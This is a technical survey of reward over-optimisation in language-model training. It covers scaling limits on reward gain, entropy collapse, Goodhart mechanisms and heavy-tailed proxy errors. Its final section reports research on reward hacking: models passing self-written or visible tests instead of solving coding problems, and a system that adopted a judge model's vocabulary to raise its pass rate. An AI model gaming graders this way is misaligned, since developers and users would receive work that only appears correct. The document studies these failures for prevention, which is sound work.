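A reward model learns from a finite number of comparisons, and this limits the achievable gain even without a limit on KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study the two limits together. In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and it is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between answers and a KL budget of K nats. They prove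 that

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain separately for the KL budget and the data. For the KL budget, the gain is at most $K/s + s\sigma^2/2$ for every positive number s, by a standard inequality. This bound is smallest at $s = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For the data, M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. This is the best-of-n calculation again, with the number of comparisons limiting the number of candidates.

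The limit from the data rises very slowly as comparisons are added. If one answer in ten is relevant to a given prompt, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.1 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow at most 4.7. Five hundred times as much data raises the limit by about half. The data become the tighter limit at a KL budget of 4.8 nats with 600 comparisons and 11 nats with 300,000.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to the upper bound. The developer takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compares every pair, which gives a complete ranking. This is far fewer than 2M candidates, but the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so when both budgets are large the achievable gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. If the labels are noisy, the developer ranks each answer by the share of its comparisons it wins, and the errors average out as the number of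 answers grows.

They recommend a KL budget that grows with log(pM), because a larger one risks over-optimisation. In their mathematical model, though, exceeding that budget does no harm. The proxy there scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data, so the policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected true reward. The gain therefore levels off without falling. The risk comes from real reward models, which can score answers too highly when those are the answers that optimisation makes more likely.

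### The evidence for the data limit

A 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family supplied the gold reward. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and sampled 600 answers to each from a small Qwen model. The gold model labeled 300 pairs of answers per prompt. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy.

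For the smallest proxy and clean labels, the curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. A curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The result was similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the exponential formula. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, the fit dropped to around 95%.

This is good evidence that the value of extra comparisons falls off quickly, but it hardly tests the square root. A curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variation with clean labels and fit slightly better than the square root with noisy ones. The two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and if they agree at both ends, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. For the larger proxies, the square root fit slightly better when the labels were clean.

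The experiment also added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt, so the proxy trained on 600 comparisons had seen only two prompts. Some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. Because the researchers fitted a and b freely, the results test the shape of the curve but not the size of the limit.

### Is the square root a general law?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues dispute that the square root describes the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. They consider a policy π that exactly maximises the reward minus λ times the KL divergence, and prove that its gain in reward is

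$$\text{gain} = \lambda\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The proof uses the fact that, for this policy, $r(y) = \lambda \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ plus a constant. If we average both sides over the new policy's answers and subtract their averages over the starting policy's answers, the constant cancels and we get the result.

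The paper goes too far in presenting this as disproving the square-root law, which is a special case of the new formula. For normally distributed rewards, both KL divergences equal $t^2\sigma^2/2$, and since λ is 1/t, the gain is $t\sigma^2$, or $\sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as before. For other rewards, the law can greatly overestimate or underestimate the gain, as a pass/fail reward shows.

| Success rate before | Success rate after | KL divergence (nats) | Actual gain | Square-root law |
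|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 94% | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.61 | 0.49 | 0.18 |

*The last column is $\sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward before training.*

If the model starts with a 50% success rate, the law is nearly exact for a small change but overestimates the gain from a larger one, because no success rate can exceed 100%. If the model starts at 1%, the law greatly underestimates the gain, because the reward varies more as successes become common. The upper limit that Bai and colleagues guessed therefore holds in general only if a larger constant replaces σ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that earlier work proved such a limit for rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

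Each additional nat of KL divergence adds less reward than the last, even when reward doesn't grow as the square root of the divergence. Under the exponential formula, the average reward rises at the rate $\mathrm{Var}_t(r)$ as t increases, and the KL divergence rises at the rate $t\,\mathrm{Var}_t(r)$. The reward therefore rises at a rate of 1/t per nat, whatever the distribution of rewards. At t = 4, this rate is a quarter of what it was at t = 1.

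The two papers differ mainly in their assumptions. Aouad and colleagues assume independent, normally distributed rewards and study what a limited number of comparisons can support. The formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues works for any distribution, but it assumes perfect optimisation and doesn't account for how much data the reward needs. Neither result predicts how an actual reinforcement learning run will go, since PPO and GRPO fell well short of the optimum when Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested them.

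### The signal fades as the model succeeds

A pass/fail reward has variance p(1 − p), where p is the success rate on the prompt. This is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%. With a perfect grader, the variance is also the rate at which the success rate rises under the exponential formula:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(1-p)$$

Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% takes 2.2 units of pressure. Going from 90% to 99% takes 2.4 units for less than a quarter of the improvement, and the next 2.3 units add only 0.9 percentage points. GRPO reduces this slowdown by dividing advantages by their spread, which changes the rate of improvement to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That rate falls to a fifth of its value, instead of a twenty-fifth, as the success rate rises from 50% to 99%.

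When every sampled answer to a prompt passes, the advantages are all zero, and dividing by the spread can't help. With 16 answers per prompt, this happens 19% of the time at a success rate of 90%, and 85% of the time at 99%.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested two remedies on maths problems. The first excluded a prompt from the loss calculation when all its answers scored the same. The second permanently dropped any prompt once the model's pass rate on it reached 90%, since easy prompts tend to stay easy. Both raised the level at which performance flattened out.

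The signal also disappears on prompts that the model never solves. The average pass rate in the training log therefore doesn't show how much signal is left. At an average of 60%, the model might solve every problem 60% of the time, which leaves plenty to learn from, or it might always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the others, in which case it has stopped learning.

### Variety runs out

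Training needs varied answers, but reinforcement learning tends to make them more alike. Researchers track this with entropy, the average of $-\log \pi$ over the tokens the model writes. It is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens and zero when it always chooses the same one. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that in one set of GRPO runs, entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero.

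The same algebra that gives the goal's rate of change explains the fall. Under the exponential formula, the entropy H of the distribution over answers changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_t(\log \pi,\; r)$$

Entropy falls when the answers the model already prefers tend to score better, as they usually do for a competent model. It rises when rare answers score well. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a similar result for the updates that real algorithms make. They also find that the covariance between an answer's probability and its score stayed mostly positive throughout training.

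They also found a simple relation between entropy and the score R on held-out tests:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. According to a 2025 blog summary of *The Entropy Mechanism*, the formula fitted 11 open models and three training algorithms. The first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, used up 73% of the entropy and produced 76% of the eventual gain. These percentages should be close if the formula is right, because $e^H$ is nearly a straight line when H is small. The score cannot rise above b − a, its value at zero entropy. The researchers could estimate this limit early, because constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the score over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

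### Does low entropy cause the plateau?

Low entropy could plausibly stop progress, because training has nothing to compare when the model's answers are identical. Consistent with this, in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), GRPO's test score levelled off at around step 175, by which point its entropy had largely run out. A variant that kept entropy stable continued to improve. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that runs whose entropy fell faster generally did worse on tests, and that taking more gradient steps on the same answers made entropy fall faster.

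Interventions give stronger evidence than timing. Cui and colleagues tested two methods that restrict updates on the small share of tokens that drove entropy down most. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, reports the results on seven maths benchmarks. One method raised the average score from 45.8 with ordinary GRPO to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model, and from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model. So b − a is a ceiling for training that does nothing to maintain entropy, and changing the algorithm can raise that ceiling.

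These methods change both the model's entropy and which tokens it learns from, so the improvement might not come from entropy. Raising entropy can also cause problems. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that maths performance suffered when entropy collapsed and also when it grew too large, probably because a very random policy seldom produces a success to learn from. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which entropy stayed up without one of Cui and colleagues' methods, but accuracy repeatedly rose and fell.

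Lowering entropy can itself raise scores. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to be more certain, using one unlabelled example, ten training steps and no reward. They report improvements comparable to those from reinforcement learning with thousands of examples. Some of the early gain from reward training may therefore come from making the model more likely to give answers it already favoured. That would explain why much of the gain comes while entropy is falling fastest, and why it can't continue once the model is nearly certain.

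Keeping entropy high can also slow early gains. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), runs with controlled entropy had lower rewards than ordinary GRPO early in training and higher rewards later. At step 120, midway through training, the methods were about equally likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but the models with controlled entropy did better with 32 attempts.

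### Returns to compute

Khatri and colleagues measured the slowdown at a much larger scale, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held out from the same dataset. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve in the compute C:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that brings half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers report a B of about 2 for their best recipe. With that value, half of $C_{\text{mid}}$ brings 20% of the total gain, and successive doublings of compute raise that share to 50%, 80%, 94% and 98%.

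When the curve was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The earliest part of each run was left out because this made the fit more stable, so the curve is a poor guide to the very first gains. The same is true of the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning.

The ceiling depended on the training method as well as the task. In one comparison, using a more precise number format in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well outside the error margin of 0.02. Longer answers and larger batches slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling, so a developer who stopped the comparison early would have chosen the worse settings. A larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the compute. So a plateau may mean that a particular training setup has reached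 its limit, and the model could still improve on the same reward with a different one.

The pass rate on held-out problems is still a proxy, because it uses the same kind of automatic check as training. In runs with small batches, the pass rate kept improving after scores on other benchmarks had stalled. Those scores did not stall in runs with larger batches.

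## What makes further optimisation harm the goal?

Further optimisation harms the goal only when the goal's covariance with the proxy is negative, meaning that higher-scoring answers tend to be worse. This can happen because the policy starts writing answers unlike those the reward model learned from, because the score leaves out something people care about, or because a few scoring errors are so large that they outweigh everything else in the score. Independent, thin-tailed noise doesn't explain a loss, and with some proxies the goal never falls.

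### Four names for a failing proxy

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise. The examples in the table are invented, and all concern a score that favours long answers.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus noise | The longest answers are better than average, but seldom the best |
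| Extremal | Proxy and goal part ways at extreme values | Answers grow longer than any reader wants |
| Causal | Proxy and goal go together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal | Careful answers tend to be long, but padding doesn't make an answer careful |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims games the proxy | A capable model works out that its grader rewards length and pads on purpose |

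The categories overlap, since a padded answer can also be too long. Regressional failure is the mildest, and discounting high scores can allow for it statistically. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply once optimisation leaves the range where the proxy and the goal are correlated.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports what looks like a causal failure in a production system that revised its own prompts. One revision adopted the judge model's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's job was to find defects, and its precision at that stayed the same. The preferred words may have been more common in good explanations without being what made them good.

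### Beyond the answers the reward model has seen

Extremal failure can happen even if the reward model is almost perfect on the answers it was tested on. Suppose the lengths of a model's answers to a prompt are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. Readers like 300 words best, and an answer's value to the goal is minus the square of its distance from 300 words, measured in hundreds of words. The reward model scores only length, giving one point per hundred words.

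This crude scorer ranks a pair of answers wrongly only when their lengths add up to more than 600 words. This happens in about 0.2% of pairs from the starting policy, and on that policy's answers the scorer's correlation with the goal is 0.94. Under the exponential formula, optimisation raises the average length but doesn't change the spread of lengths.

| Average length | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Change in goal | Pairs of current answers ranked correctly |
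|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.8% |
| 250 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.75 | 92% |
| 300 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.00 | 50% |
| 350 | 4.5 | 1.5 | +0.75 | 8% |
| 400 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 450 | 12.5 | 2.5 | −1.25 | 0.0% |

Only the answers change between rows, but by 400 words the same reward model ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE scores stopped matching labellers' judgements when applied to summaries from a policy trained with human feedback.

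More comparisons of the same kind would hardly help. Among 10,000 pairs from the starting policy, there would be only about 23 in which the shorter answer wins because the longer one is too long. Real labellers disagree with one another far more often than that.

In this example, the change in the goal is exactly $\sqrt{2}\,d - d^2/2$, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form to best-of-n. A score that keeps increasing linearly where the goal curves downward is therefore enough to produce this kind of rise and fall.

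How far the policy has moved does put a limit on the damage. Wahi notes that if the proxy's error on every answer lies within a range of width M, the average gap between proxy and goal can grow by at most

$$M\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$$

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much probability can shift at a given KL divergence. At 0.02 nats the gap can grow by at most a tenth of M. At 2 nats the limit reaches M, so it no longer rules anything out.

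But even a small change in the policy can lead to errors. In another of Wahi's examples, a shift of 0.013 nats towards a wrongly scored answer leaves a larger gap between proxy and goal than a shift of 0.28 nats away from it. A KL budget limits the worst-case harm but doesn't separate harmful small changes from harmless ones.

### Attributes that the score leaves out

A proxy can also do harm through what it omits, even if it is right about everything it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes. The goal U rises with each attribute. A resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, prevents having more of everything, because C also rises with each attribute. The proxy rises with J of the attributes (J < L) and ignores the rest.

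Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles at a maximum of the proxy, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and raise the proxy by using the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, so the proxy would not yet be at a maximum.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The goal is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The paper starts the system with high diversity and well-being. The table gives numbers for one such case, in which revenue and engagement move together, and so do diversity and well-being.

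| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The turn comes from what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, the value of spending a little more of the resource on an attribute. For attribute i it is

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

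which equals $1/(2s_i)$ here. At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so trading diversity for revenue helps. At 5 and 5 the sensitivities are equal. Beyond that point each trade costs more than it brings. Raising revenue and engagement from 6 to 7 adds 2 to the proxy and takes about 5.5 from diversity and well-being combined.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. Roughly, going too far in any direction must make the world either infeasible or bad, and an ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough. Fully optimising any incomplete proxy then pushes the goal below any chosen level. In the recommender example, the harm is limited. Resource use there is a sum of squares, so pushing diversity below zero frees no resources, and the goal stops falling at 14.1.

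The same model explains the early gain. If the proxy consists of the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, and the optimiser never wastes resources, then any small enough rise in the proxy also raises the goal. An incomplete proxy is therefore a good guide while the things it measures are scarce, but a recommender that started at 6 and 3.7 would do harm from the first step. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest periodically changing the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most.

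For a language model, the attributes might be how confident, thorough, brief and candid an answer is. The resource limit is harder to apply, because a weak model can probably become clearer and more accurate at the same time, and has to trade one quality for another only when it can no longer improve them together. The theorem also assumes that optimisation reaches the proxy's maximum, but real training runs usually stop well short of it.

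### Rare, enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a proxy that equals the goal plus an error, and ask how often the error is very large. An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A normally distributed error is light-tailed.

Suppose half of a model's answers are good, worth +1, and half are bad, worth −1. The scorer adds an error to each value that is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability $1/x^3$. A developer keeps only the answers that score above a threshold.

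| Threshold | Answers that pass | Good answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 52% | 96% |
| 5 | 1% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65% |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 51.5% |

Before error is added, a good answer scores two points higher than a bad one. At a threshold of 2, that difference nearly always determines which answers pass. At a threshold of 100, a good answer passes if its error exceeds 99 and a bad one if its error exceeds 101, which is almost as likely.

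If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, stricter selection would keep helping. To pass a threshold of 5, a good answer would need an error above 4 and a bad one would need an error above 6. Errors above 6 are about 32,000 times rarer than errors above 4.

Kwa and colleagues prove both patterns under broader conditions, as long as the error is independent of the goal. When the error's tail is heavy and much heavier than the goal's, the average value rises as selection becomes stricter, then falls, ending at its starting level. When the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, selection can raise the average value as high as one likes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimisation is merely useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful, and proves that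 the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which occurs.

A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. With the heavy-tailed error from the example, suppose a policy raises the share of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The average proxy reward rises by about 15, while the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million in one answer out of 100,000 gets the same increase with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. At that divergence, a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1 could add at most 0.02 to the average.

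Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite average, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. Multiplying the KL penalty by a larger constant therefore doesn't help. Such a policy achieves the goal about as well as the original model, because nearly all of its answers are the same.

If the goal and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, then as the developer relaxes the penalty, the best policy under it improves without bound.

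The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Training can reinforce a one-in-a-billion answer only after sampling it. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded reward prevents this failure. A pass/fail reward is bounded, so it can't cause this failure, though it can still reward exploits.

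The available evidence also suggests that existing reward models are light-tailed. The researchers generated 16,000 answers with Llama 7B-chat and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that gave the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the starting policy, but its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

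The gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments eventually fell, although it should have kept rising if only the tails of the errors mattered. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because the errors depended on the goal. They describe a scorer that is exact about very good and very bad answers but noisy about middling ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers that were overrated by chance, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

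### A boundary that turns the path

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to explain why further optimisation starts to harm the goal. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later actions for less. These frequencies form a vector, and the policy's expected reward is the dot product of that vector with the vector of rewards. Each reward function is therefore a direction, and training on a proxy moves the policy's vector as far as possible in the proxy's direction. The achievable vectors fill a solid with flat faces, because frequencies can't be negative and must fit the environment's rules.

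Suppose the proxy and the goal point 40° apart. Inside the solid, each unit of movement in the proxy's direction raises the proxy by 1 and the goal by cos 40°, or about 0.77. Then the path meets a face and has to slide along it. If the line perpendicular to that face lies halfway between the proxy and goal directions, each further unit of movement raises the proxy by about 0.34 and lowers the goal by the same amount.

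Some turns do no harm. If the goal had been only 10° from the proxy, it would still have risen after the turn, by 0.17 per unit. The goal can fall only if its angle to the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular. Each new face bends the path further from the proxy's direction, so harm becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

The picture leads to a stopping rule. A developer who believes that the goal lies within an angle θ of the proxy should stop when

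$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times (\text{the same ratio before any boundary})$$

If a step is at an angle ψ from the proxy, and the goal is at most θ from the proxy, then in the worst case the goal is ψ + θ from the step. In that case the step lowers the goal if ψ + θ exceeds 90°, which is equivalent to cos ψ < sin θ. In the example, the ratio cos ψ is 0.34 after the turn, which is below sin 40° = 0.64, so the developer stops at the face. With a bound of 10°, the threshold is 0.17, so the developer is right to continue.

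The rule is safe because it is based on the worst case, but a developer who follows it can miss gains. If the goal had been 40° from the proxy on the other side, it would have risen by 0.87 per unit after the turn, and the developer would have given up that increase.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. It prevented every loss from over-optimisation, but following it meant losing, on average, between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. In the random environments the average loss was about 10% and the median was close to zero, while in grids with a cliff to avoid, both were above 40%.

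The rule would be hard to apply to a language model. Someone would have to bound the angle, and the guarantee no longer holds if the bound is too small. The vector would also need an entry for every possible answer.

A deeper difference is that, in the geometry, a rare answer is as easy to promote as a common one. In the three-answer example, the proxy and goal directions are 120° apart, so moving straight towards the proxy would harm the goal at once, whereas the exponential formula gave an early gain. For language models, covariance under the current policy is therefore a better guide to the next step than the angle.

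### Is the rise and fall inevitable?

Karwowski and colleagues sampled 30,400 combinations of environment, goal and proxy, and performance on the goal rose and then fell in only 19.3% of them. That percentage depends on how they sampled the proxies, but the result shows that optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this rise and fall.

Errors in the proxy do harm only if they change which answers optimisation favours. Wahi gives the simplest example of harmless error, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, possibly by a lot, but the answers are ranked perfectly. Best-of-n therefore picks the same answers it would have picked with the true reward, and the true reward never declines.

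Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods, but their own analysis allows three other outcomes. They place each answer at its percentile u in the proxy's ranking of the starting policy's answers. Write r(u) for the average value to the goal at that percentile. The average value of best-of-n is then

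$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

and it changes with n at the rate

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

The factor $1 + n\log u$ is negative for percentiles below $e^{-1/n}$ and positive above. Increasing n slightly therefore shifts probability to answers above the 37th percentile when n = 1, above the 78th when n = 4, and above the 98th when n = 64. The goal peaks when the answers gaining probability are no better, on a weighted average, than those losing it. Under the exponential formula, the goal likewise peaks when the covariance reaches zero.

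Whether further optimisation harms the goal depends on how the answers' value under the goal changes as their proxy ranking rises. In the examples below, good answers are worth 1 and all others are worth 0.

| Outcome | Goal along the proxy's ranking | Where the good answers are | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | rises throughout | top half | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
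| Rise, then fall | rises, then falls near the top | 50th to 99th percentile | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Immediate decline | falls throughout | bottom half | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Decline, then recovery | falls, then rises near the top | bottom half and top 1% | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.92 |

*Average value of the answer that best-of-n selects.*

For the average value to rise and then fall, its rate of change at n = 1 must also be positive. If the goal peaks too low in the ranking, the average falls from the start. For example, if the only good answers lie between the 40th and 50th percentiles, the average value is 0.10 for a single draw and 0.09 for the best of two, and it keeps falling as n grows. Likewise, the average can fall and then rise only if its rate of change at n = 1 is negative. If the goal's minimum is low enough in the ranking, the average rises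 from the start.

The curve can turn at most once if the goal changes direction at most once along the ranking. Khalaf and colleagues state that this limit holds for any goal, which is too strong. Suppose the good answers lie between the 50th and 60th percentiles and in the top 1%. The average value rises from 0.11 at n = 1 to 0.13 at n = 2, falls to 0.09 at n = 7, and then climbs towards 1, so the curve turns twice.

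Wahi shows that the effect of optimisation depends heavily on which answers the proxy overrates. In its example, a model has five possible answers, and two proxies each overrate one of them by as much as 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first proxy gives its highest score to a poor answer that the model writes 0.5% of the time. Under best-of-n, the average value of the model's answers rises from 0.31 to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as n increases. The second proxy overrates a worthless answer that the model already gives half the time, and the average value falls from the start.

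## When do exploits overtake honest solutions under automatic grading?

Under automatic grading, exploits overtake honest solutions sooner when the model already produces exploits occasionally, the grader reliably accepts them, and honest attempts at the same problems mostly fail. The order of the training problems also affects the timing. Most of the evidence comes from models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and loopholes that researchers left open on purpose, so it is a better guide to what makes exploits take over sooner than to when they would take over in a large production run.

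### The starting rate didn't settle the onset

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) contains the largest set of measurements, from 325 GRPO runs on programming problems using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs covered 33 recipes, which differed in settings such as the starting model, the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt. The models wrote more than 19 million answers, using about 9,000 GPU-hours.

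In 305 of the runs, the model could supply its own test and earn full reward for passing it. In the other 20, it could earn full reward by passing only the examples in the prompt. The researchers labelled each answer as correct, an exploit or other, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers were exploits. Some exploits were correct programs that counted as exploits because their tests were too weak to catch wrong ones, so onset doesn't exactly mark the point at which the goal starts to fall.

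In these runs, a model that hardly exploited at first could reach onset quickly, and much sooner than one that exploited more from the start. For the same starting model, changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per prompt also moved the onset. Even repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different steps by chance.

Jessica Li's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (Prime Intellect, 2026) found the starting rate much more informative. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run secretly rewarded a different word.

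| Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half of them had it |
|---|---|
| 0.16% | more than 100 (48% at step 100) |
| 0.31% | 45 |
| 0.47% | 44 |
| 1.56% | 18 |
| 7.81% | 11 |
| 83.59% | 0 |

The report concludes that no starting rate is low enough to be safe, and that rarity only slows an exploit down. That holds for the rates it tested, but each batch had 128 stories, so even the rarest word appeared about once every five steps. The lowest rates are also rough estimates, since they correspond to one, two and three appearances in 640 stories.

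The slowdown for rare words falls between the predictions of the two theories of how exploits overtake honest solutions. A word that started five times rarer, at 0.31% instead of 1.56%, took 45 steps instead of 18. Scaled from the 18-step result, the exponential formula predicts about 25 steps for the rarer word, and the theory of plain gradient training with separate logits predicts about 90.

The two studies differ mainly in what they held constant. Prime Intellect used one model and one prompt, and changed only the word. Deng and colleagues compared different models and recipes across nearly 1,000 problems, so a single starting rate averages over many problems and many ways of exploiting them. In their runs with visible examples, the answers that passed only the examples were mostly flawed attempts at a real solution. Programs written just to reproduce the example outputs were much rarer,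 but they eventually took over. The model probably learns little about the next problem from a flawed attempt that passes on one, whereas writing for the visible examples works on all of them.

How readily a model carries exploits over from one problem to another may also depend on the model family. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems, with 26 kinds of exploit, produced exploits less readily than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry exploits over to other problems. In fine-tuning tests, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did this much more readily. Qwen 3 models did learn to exploit in the SimHack runs, but there the same loophole was open on every problem.

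### Simulating a run before training it

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that accounts for this spread between problems. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that the model's next answer will be correct, an exploit or something else. The starting probabilities come from answers the model wrote before training. At each step, the simulator samples answers using these probabilities, scores each one against the others for the same problem, as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities for every problem.

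For each problem, let $\Delta$ be the change since the start of training in the log-odds of an exploit against the "other" category. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

$$\Delta \leftarrow (1 + \eta A)\,\Delta + \eta\, b$$

where $\eta$ follows the learning rate. The term $A$ strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and $b$ adds new ones. Both depend on all the answers in the batch, so a rewarded exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on another. Correct answers have their own equation of the same form. The researchers fitted the strength of these influences to the records of real runs.

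The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model under a single recipe, then used it to predict the onset for the larger model under eight recipes. Each prediction came from 100 simulated runs. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets across the recipes was 0.85. When they instead used five real runs of a recipe to predict five others, the error was 23.5% and the correlation was 0.67. The ten small runs used about as much compute as three runs of the larger model.

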